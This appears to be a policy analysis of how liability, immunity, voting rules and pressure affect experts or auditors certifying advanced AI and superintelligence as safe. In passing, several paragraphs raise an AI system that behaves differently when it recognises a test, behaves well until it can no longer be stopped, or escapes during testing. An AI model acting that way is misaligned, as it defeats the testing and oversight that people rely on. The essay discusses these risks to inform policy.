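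### Approvals that would protect the developer

Some proposals would give AI developers legal protection in return for private certification. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. In its original form, the bill would have given developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposed letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. In return, developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models.

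*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that states have since begun building markets of this kind for everyday but serious risks, such as unreliable business software or chatbots that might steer a teenager towards self-harm. It argues that verification of catastrophic risks is too important to be optional. That seems right, because a developer with a dangerous model has the most reason not to volunteer it for inspection.

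Supporters of these proposals hope that legal protection will attract companies that would otherwise avoid inspection. But this protection would also make each approval worth a lot of money to the company applying for it. Vale had a reason to look for a lenient verifier because it needed a declaration to keep using its dam, and a developer that needed one to avoid lawsuits would have a similar reason.

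The protection would also change whom victims could sue. If a certificate blocked or weakened their claims against a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, they would turn to the verifier, which might have assets of $10 million. They could then recover very little, and their claim could ruin the verifier over harm the developer had caused. Ball's narrower version avoids some of this, since developers would remain liable for harm that did not involve customer misuse. A state could avoid more of it by requiring developers to compensate victims even when a verifier had approved the model.

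California lawmakers want independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from creating new auditing duties for catastrophic AI risks, but the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Independence and protection for auditors

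Proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover auditors' independence in much more detail than their liability. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate asking for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently", with standards set by the government (ARI (2026)). The letter proposes no rule on who pays if an auditor is wrong.

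The July FRONTIER text would require verifiers to report their funding sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry. For a separate annual audit, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay for the work. A federal watchdog would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

Under these rules, developers would still choose their verifiers, so the main weakness from Brumadinho would remain. Only about five companies would be large enough to need a verifier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A verifier that refused one model could therefore lose a fifth of its possible customers. The government could remove this pressure by choosing and paying the verifiers, or by testing the models itself, as the SAFE AI Act would.

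*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more limited kind of signature. It describes four assurance levels, from audits of a single system over a short period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor who stated the level would show readers how far to trust the result. This would also help the auditor in court, because a claimant could not reasonably treat a brief inspection with limited access as a guarantee against deliberate concealment.

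Evaluators may also need protection from the companies they criticise. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for legal safe harbours for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems in good faith and report them responsibly. Without one, a researcher who bypasses a model's safeguards to test them may break the company's terms of use, and the company can close the account or threaten to sue. Such a safe harbour would not protect an auditor who mistakenly declared a system safe.

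## Would fear of blame stop a panel from certifying superintelligence?

Suppose governments adopted the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* and appointed a panel to say when it could end. Fear of blame might make the panel never approve ending it. But the members' own interests could also lead them to accept far more risk than the public should, even if they all feared being put on trial.

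### How much risk a self-interested expert would accept

Suppose one expert decides alone and considers only the personal consequences. Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that the system is unsafe. If the expert certifies the system and it is safe, they gain g, mostly in reputation. If it is unsafe, they lose L, which covers prison, damages, legal costs and disgrace. If they refuse to certify it, they lose d whether or not it is safe, because developers and politicians will be angry.

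On average, clearing the system is worth (1 − p)g − pL to the expert, and refusing is worth −d. Clearing is the better choice when the first amount is larger, which happens if

p < (g + d) / (g + L).

Society can make the same calculation. If a safe system brings a benefit B and an unsafe one does harm H, society should accept the system when p is below B / (B + H). The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

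| Who decides | Gain if safe | Loss if unsafe | Cost of refusing | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full legal exposure | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1% |
| Expert with immunity | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| Exposed expert under pressure to approve | 1 | 99 | 4 | 5% |
| Society | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | about 0.01% |

Immunity still leaves the expert with a possible loss of 9, because they could be disgraced. In this example immunity does harm, because an expert without it already accepts a hundred times as much risk as society should, and immunity raises that to a thousand times. Immunity helps only where the expert would otherwise accept less risk than society should. That may be true of drugs for pancreatic cancer, for which Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the US regulator's standard was much too strict.

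Society's limit for superintelligence depends on how bad extinction would be, and people disagree enormously about that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would give them about 1,400. A gamble between 1,400 years and immediate death then gives a longer expected life than a certain 40 years, as long as the risk of death is below 97%. The formula for society's limit gives the same figure, with a benefit of 1,360 years and a harm of 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

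Bostrom's figures count only people alive today. By those figures, an expert who refuses to certify at a 1% risk of extinction is far too cautious, and immunity would improve the panel's decisions. If the lives of people who might be born later count too, extinction is a far greater harm than the loss of 40 years each for the living, and the highest acceptable risk could easily fall to 0.01% or below. Whether immunity would make a panel's decisions better or worse therefore depends on whether those future lives count, and AI researchers have no special authority to settle that question.

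Bostrom's 97% also comes from comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never launching it. When he lets the decision-maker wait while safety research continues, the best choice in his models is often to pause for months or a few years once a capable system exists. He says the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

An expert who would feel responsible for the victims has a larger L than the law alone imposes, and legal immunity does not reduce the part that comes from guilt.

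### Why extinction weakens the threat of punishment

Legal punishment has a maximum. Nobody can lose more than they own, so a certifier's thinly funded subsidiary has little to fear from a huge claim. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, concluded that such defendants, whom lawyers call judgment-proof, will do too many dangerous things and may take too little care. Prison time is also limited, by the length of the expert's life, so the threat is about the same for a thousand deaths as for a million.

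AI could cause harm far beyond this limit. In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the policy researcher Dean Ball opposed a ban and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, defended one. Ball generally prefers to let courts deal with harm after it happens. But he accepted that if someone used OpenAI's model to create a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt the company and leave most of the loss unpaid. If everyone died, he said, liability "does not help you".

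Extinction would leave no judge, prosecutor or claimant, so a court can punish only the failures that people survive. The law therefore deters an expert less when a failure is more likely to kill everyone. Let s be the share of failures that are survivable. If legal punishment is the only loss the expert considers, the expert's limit becomes (g + d) / (g + sL). For the exposed expert in the table, the limit rises from 1% to about 9% if one failure in ten is survivable, and to about 50% if only one in a hundred is.

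If a certified superintelligence killed everyone, the expert would die too, which is a strong reason to be careful. But no law can make that reason stronger or weaker, and it does not always favour refusal. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a 75-year-old with 12 years left to live could accept a 99% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years of life. He concludes that the old and the ill should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy. Governments tend to fill scientific panels with senior people, who may therefore have more personal reason to approve it.

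Fear of lawsuits could hardly explain why a panel refused to certify a system solely because it might cause extinction, since no one would be left to sue. But that fear would distort what the panel examined. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would leave thousands of families able to sue, so a panel afraid of lawsuits would study cyberattacks exhaustively. Its members would have less personal incentive to study how a system might escape human control.

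Some legal scholars want courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when their technology causes a smaller accident. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in cases of smaller harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system kills ten people, and that one in a thousand such accidents would instead have caused $10 trillion of damage. A court could add a thousandth of that amount, $10 billion, to the damages the developer owes.

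The method requires courts to estimate such odds, and American constitutional law limits punitive damages. It also requires the small accidents to happen. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that it would fail for dangers that give no warning. An AI system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped would be such a danger. And $10 billion is far more than a panel member or a small auditing firm could pay, so the proposal would make developers more careful but have little effect on certifiers.

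Insurance could put more money behind a promise of safety. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers could reduce catastrophic risks in the AI industry by monitoring the companies they cover, but that this is unlikely unless governments require it. He works for a company that insures AI, although it did not pay for the research. He prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to stop the others from taking risks. But no insurer would have to pay a claim after human extinction, so the premium would not reflect that risk.

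*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) lists "underdeterrence" among the reasons societies neglect rare catastrophes. When scientists certify a superintelligence, too little deterrence is a more serious problem than excessive fear of the courts.

### How the voting rule changes the outcome

If a panel of twenty must be unanimous, it might refuse a certificate even when almost every member favours it. If each member would independently agree with probability 0.9, the chance that all twenty agree is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Other voting rules give very different results. In the last column of the table, the system is unsafe and has misled the members so badly that each has a 50% chance of approving it.

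| Votes needed out of 20 | Chance of clearing a safe system (each member 90% likely to agree) | Chance of clearing an unsafe system (each member 50% likely to agree) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | About one in a million |
| 18 | 68% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 99% | 2% |
| 11 | Almost 100% | 41% |

Fifteen votes looks like a good compromise for most technologies, but a 2% chance of clearing an unsafe superintelligence is not reassuring. If the developer can keep applying, an unsafe system would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in twenty independent attempts. A panel that lets developers reapply should therefore require new evidence each time.

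Independence is the least realistic assumption here. Panel members would read the same papers, study the same test results and probably know one another. If they all shared one judgment, unanimity would be no harder to reach than a single vote, and the panel would clear the safe system 90% of the time and the unsafe one 50% of the time. Real panels fall between full independence and a single shared judgment, so a unanimity rule would block fewer safe systems and fewer unsafe ones than the table shows. Members with different training and separate access to the system would make the rule work better, but would also lead to more refusals.

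### How sharing responsibility can make a group bolder

Working in a group can also reduce what each member stands to lose. If twenty people share the blame equally, a loss of 99 becomes about 5 each. A member who still expects a full gain of 1 from a correct clearance will accept a risk of up to 17% instead of 1%.

This happens only if the members divide the blame more than the credit. If they share both equally, each gains 0.05 from a correct clearance and loses 4.95 from a false one, and the limit returns to 1%. Scientists may well expect to keep more of the credit than the blame, because each can list a historic panel on a CV, while an angry public would struggle to remember twenty names. But prosecutors can stop the blame from being divided by charging every member in full, as they did at L'Aquila, where the first judge treated seven men as one body.

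A unanimity rule also puts all the pressure on the last holdout once the other nineteen members have agreed. Suppose the panel shares blame and credit equally, but only the holdout faces a penalty of 4 for refusing. The most risk the holdout would accept then rises from 1% to 81%. The other members' agreement may also persuade the holdout that their doubts are mistaken, even if several of the nineteen gave in for the same reason. A rule meant to give every doubter a veto can therefore produce a unanimous certificate that few members would have signed alone.

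Secret first votes would reduce this effect, because members would commit to a judgment before they knew who else had doubts. The panel could then publish each member's first and final judgments, so outsiders could see how many members changed their minds and ask why.

### Whether blame would make the prohibition permanent

The most common fear about a conditional ban is that nobody will ever agree to lift it. Bostrom warns that a pause could become a "de facto permaban" and thinks the danger is greatest when one international body has broad discretion over timing.

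He attributes the delay to people giving much more weight to an immediate danger than to a distant one, not to fear of blame. On each proposed launch date they would rather wait, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. The same can happen when the decision-makers change. If they are always healthy and middle-aged, each group has good personal reasons to wait a few decades, and so will the next. Competition between countries or companies would normally end such delays, but a worldwide prohibition would remove that competition.

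Fear of blame would add to this problem because a panel can refuse to certify and leave the decision to its successors. If members served for three years, they would only have to keep refusing until their terms ended. Meanwhile, by Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and their families would have no way to blame the panel.

A voting rule could also cause very long delays even if no member feared blame. If each new panel voted once in its three-year term and had to be unanimous, clearing a system that 90% of experts considered safe would take about 25 years on average. If fifteen votes were enough, the first panel would almost certainly clear it.

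Ball's objections to any system that needs "some group of people to say affirmatively yes" before a company may proceed have little to do with fear of blame. He thinks a law would have to define superintelligence and would end up banning useful systems, and that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to protect themselves. He also points out that researchers have to build at least large parts of a system to learn whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and it might become a dangerous monopoly.

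His comparison with aviation points to a bigger obstacle than blame, which is that a superintelligence panel would at first have no specific rules to apply. Aviation regulators check specific claims, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, and do not ask manufacturers to prove that a plane will never crash. Certifiers in other fields have kept signing under the threat of lawsuits, partly because they could show that they had followed rules like these. The drug regulator's staff have such rules as well as immunity, and the Kyoto board kept issuing carbon credits without immunity in most countries. If the prohibition became permanent, the lack of a standard that anyone could meet would be a more likely cause than the panel members' fear of prison.

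### Refusing because the evidence is too weak

Tegmark expects that no company could yet make a convincing case that its superintelligence was safe, so he thinks a panel would be right to refuse certification. He would be content to wait 20 years for such a case. He wants companies to prove safety to independent experts with no money at stake, as drug makers do, and he cites the rule that a nuclear plant's designers must show that a meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years.

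Under the formula, if society's limit is 10% and the exposed expert's is 1%, fear of blame causes a wrong refusal only when the expert estimates the risk at between 1% and 10%. At 30%, an expert with no fear of blame would refuse too. Governments could test for this effect by asking panel members for anonymous estimates before they vote. If most put the risk below society's limit and then refused to sign, blame would be a plausible explanation. Tegmark would be right if their private estimates were high enough to justify refusing.

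Estimates of the danger vary so much that both patterns are possible. Ball put the chance of AI causing doom at 0.01% during the debate, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot because he does not consider the concept serious. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the Statement, said no argument could bring his estimate below 1%. Both figures are guesses about AI in general, whereas a panel would judge a particular system after years of further research. But if the social limit were 0.01%, Ball's estimate would equal it and Labenz's would be at least a hundred times the limit.

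Such a disagreement would be hard to settle by testing. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 independent trials without a failure, and for a rate below 0.01% they need about 30,000. Humanity could launch an uncontrolled superintelligence only once, so the trials would have to use weaker systems or artificial settings. A capable system might also behave differently when it recognised a test.

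In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes any one test 90% of the time, and a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. If the risk stayed the same between tests, the safer system would have a 59% chance of passing five in a row, and the more dangerous one a 33% chance. Five straight passes would therefore leave an examiner unsure which of the two systems they had. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't show that the risk is as low as 0.01%.

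Launching within a year or two is usually the best choice in Bostrom's model, unless the system starts out very risky. His decision-maker accepts a high risk, so modest evidence is enough. A panel with a risk limit of 0.01% would refuse to certify the system on the same results. Its refusal would reflect both real uncertainty and its own choice of how much uncertainty to tolerate, and it should acknowledge that choice.

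### Reporting a consensus without signing anything

The Statement calls for "broad scientific consensus", which does not strictly require a certificate. A panel could describe what researchers believe and let a government decide whether that amounts to consensus. No one prominent seems to have advocated this approach for superintelligence, but the International AI Safety Report already describes the range of expert opinion without recommending policies, so the approach would be a natural choice for cautious scientists.

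A panel that published a survey of opinion and said clearly that it was not granting permission would probably be well protected, because it would have much the same defence as the six L'Aquila scientists.

The drawback of this protection is that a minister would then decide whether to grant permission based on the report. Weil argues that liability barely influences government officials, who respond more to political incentives than financial ones, and that the law shields many governments from claims anyway. If scientists signed nothing and the minister could not be sued, legal exposure would hardly affect the decision. The minister could also exaggerate what the scientists had said, as the official at L'Aquila did.

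The word "consensus" makes exaggeration easier. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a round-up of reactions to the Statement, Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares signed it even though he would have written a different one. Signing was reasonable, since campaigns need allies, but a consensus that superintelligence was safe could hide disagreements in the same way. One scientist might sign a sentence calling the risk "low" because they put it at 0.001%, and another because they put it at 2%. If society accepted a risk of at most 0.01%, only the first scientist's estimate would justify lifting the ban.

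Scientists can publish their risk estimates instead of certifying superintelligence as safe. If a report stated that 14 of 20 panel members put the risk above 1%, a minister would find it hard to claim that the experts had approved.

### Pressure to approve

A panel that wrongly certifies a technology as safe may be blamed only years later, if at all, while an applicant can punish a refusal immediately. This conflict of interest is why Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to letting AI developers choose their own certifiers. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk stands to lose money if the assessment is wrong.

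Earlier cases, in which the certifiers all had reasons to fear a mistake, support his concern. The Brumadinho auditors approved a dam for the company that paid them, the Kyoto board heard complaints almost entirely from businesses it had disappointed, and American drug reviewers approved far more medicines just before their deadlines.

Pressure to approve is especially dangerous when a failure could cause extinction. If only one failure in ten is survivable, the exposed expert will approve a system with up to about a 9% chance of being unsafe. Adding a penalty of 4 for refusing raises that limit to 46%, even though the legal punishment stays the same.

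Pressure to certify could come from the government as well as the applicant. Ball calls AI development a national security priority and thinks a country would lose a great deal by slowing down while others did not. A government that agreed with him could see a refusal to certify as helping a rival. It might accuse the panel's members of disloyalty, which would hurt them more than a complaint from the applicant.

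Public opinion could instead encourage a panel to refuse. In the poll that Hardin cites, 73% of Americans supported robust regulation of AI and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Politicians might therefore reward a panel for refusing, at least until a rival seemed close to building superintelligence. Pressure to approve could then grow within weeks. The same panel might refuse too readily for ten years and approve too readily in the eleventh, so predictions of permanent prohibition and rushed approval don't really conflict.

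Pressure to approve superintelligence seems a greater danger than fear of blame. The worst failures would leave nobody to punish the panel, while companies and governments that wanted approval could punish a refusal soon afterward. Excessive caution would be more likely if developers could neither choose nor pay the panel and no country were racing to build superintelligence.

### What each protection removes and what it costs

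Measures that reduce an expert's personal loss from wrongly certifying a technology as safe also make the expert more willing to certify it. Other measures change what the expert has to declare or who else shares the decision.

| Protection | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Lawsuits and, in its widest form, prosecution | Victims may have no remedy, and careless experts escape |
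| Indemnity | Damages and legal bills | Somebody else pays, and the expert still faces prison and disgrace |
| Gross-negligence standard | Liability for ordinary carelessness | Experts have less legal reason to be careful |
| Safe harbour for following a procedure | Doubt about how much care is enough | Box-ticking, and false confidence if the procedure is weak or out of date |
| Published probabilities and dissents | Blame for claiming certainty or for a colleague's vote | Members become easier to pressure individually |
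| Staged approval | The need to judge everything at once | Delay, and no protection if a stage cannot be reversed |
| Separate political decision | Responsibility for choosing the acceptable risk | Politicians may ignore or misquote the experts |
| Compensation fund | Victims' need to sue the panel | Developers pay a levy, and the fund may be too small |

Immunity, indemnity and the gross-negligence standard help recruit experts, since few people will risk their homes for an unpaid position. But they don't protect experts from what they might lose by refusing to certify. Immunity also removes a reason for caution, so a government that grants it should reduce the incentives to approve by choosing the members itself, paying them the same whatever they decide, and stopping them from working for applicants afterwards.

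*Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that some commentators think lawsuits over wildfires may lead to more destructive fires, while nobody complains that lawsuits over rising seas make the flooding worse. This is probably because some people exposed to wildfire claims are trying to reduce the danger, such as those who deliberately burn undergrowth to prevent larger fires, and suing them may stop that work. A competent certifier also reduces danger, so there is a better case for protecting certifiers than for protecting the developers who create the danger.

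Lawmakers have tended to offer legal protection to developers rather than certifiers. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the original SB 813, describes one such protection, civil immunity. When the bill stalled that year, its supporters planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection for companies (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)). Offering developers protection in exchange for certification puts more pressure on the certifier without reducing what the certifier can lose.

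Senator McNerney's office announced that California's governor has since signed a later version, which sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations from January 2027. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's legislative analysis defines these organisations as auditors with proven expertise in, among other things, judging whether systems "substantially exceed minimum compliance requirements". An auditor could defend that judgement more easily than a declaration that a system is safe.

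A safe harbour can make certifiers more careful if the procedure it requires is good. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives people with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability, under which they pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor with $10 million could cause $100 million of harm, and that a thorough inspection costs $500,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 7%. The inspection reduces expected harm by $3 million. Under strict liability, it reduces the auditor's own expected loss by only $300,000 (3% of $10 million), so the auditor skips it. If inspecting protects the auditor from liability, it saves them an expected $1 million (10% of $10 million), so they do it.

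The example works only if the court or regulator knows which inspection is worth doing. Trout reports that critics of regulation through insurance have found insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by box-checking. A safe harbour for superintelligence could encourage the same behaviour if officials wrote the checklist before anyone understood the danger. It should expire after a year or two unless independent researchers confirm that the tests still find serious faults.

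Publishing each member's estimate lets experts be honest about uncertainty. An expert who put the risk at 3% has not lied if disaster follows, although the victims' families may not accept that defense. Publication might also lead members to exaggerate the risk slightly to protect themselves, but this would distort the panel's findings less than a refusal would, because readers can see the number and allow for the exaggeration.

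Tegmark's version of staged approval would divide AI systems into classes, with light requirements for a translation program and much heavier ones for a system that can design proteins or DNA. Bostrom recommends building a capable system quickly and then moving slowly towards full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety by studying the actual system. Both plans would let a panel sign a series of modest statements, for example that a system may run for six months on isolated computers. But Tegmark wants nobody to build a superintelligence before it can be controlled, whereas Bostrom would pause after it is built. If the system could escape during testing, permission to build it would be the irreversible step, and the panel would need its strongest evidence before giving that permission.

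With a separate political decision, scientists would estimate p, and elected representatives would decide how much risk to accept and whether future generations count. Each group is best placed to answer its own question. The Statement already asks for "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement. Members of parliament could not then claim that the experts had chosen the limit, and scientists would not have to defend in court a view about the value of unborn people. This works best if parliament sets the limit before it sees the panel's estimate, so that it can't choose a number that lets the favoured system pass.

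A compensation fund would pay victims without making them prove that a panel member was negligent. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), borrows a model from nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for the most serious AI accidents, up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. Certifiers would presumably be free from lawsuits over those accidents, while victims would still have a well-insured defendant. The paper notes that a company's solvency already limits what it can pay, so the cap is less generous to developers than it looks.

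Investors could supply money beyond what insurers can offer. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. Developers with better safety standards could pay less interest, which would reward caution long before any trial. The interest rate would still not reflect the risk of extinction, because bondholders who expected to die in the disaster would not care about losing their capital.
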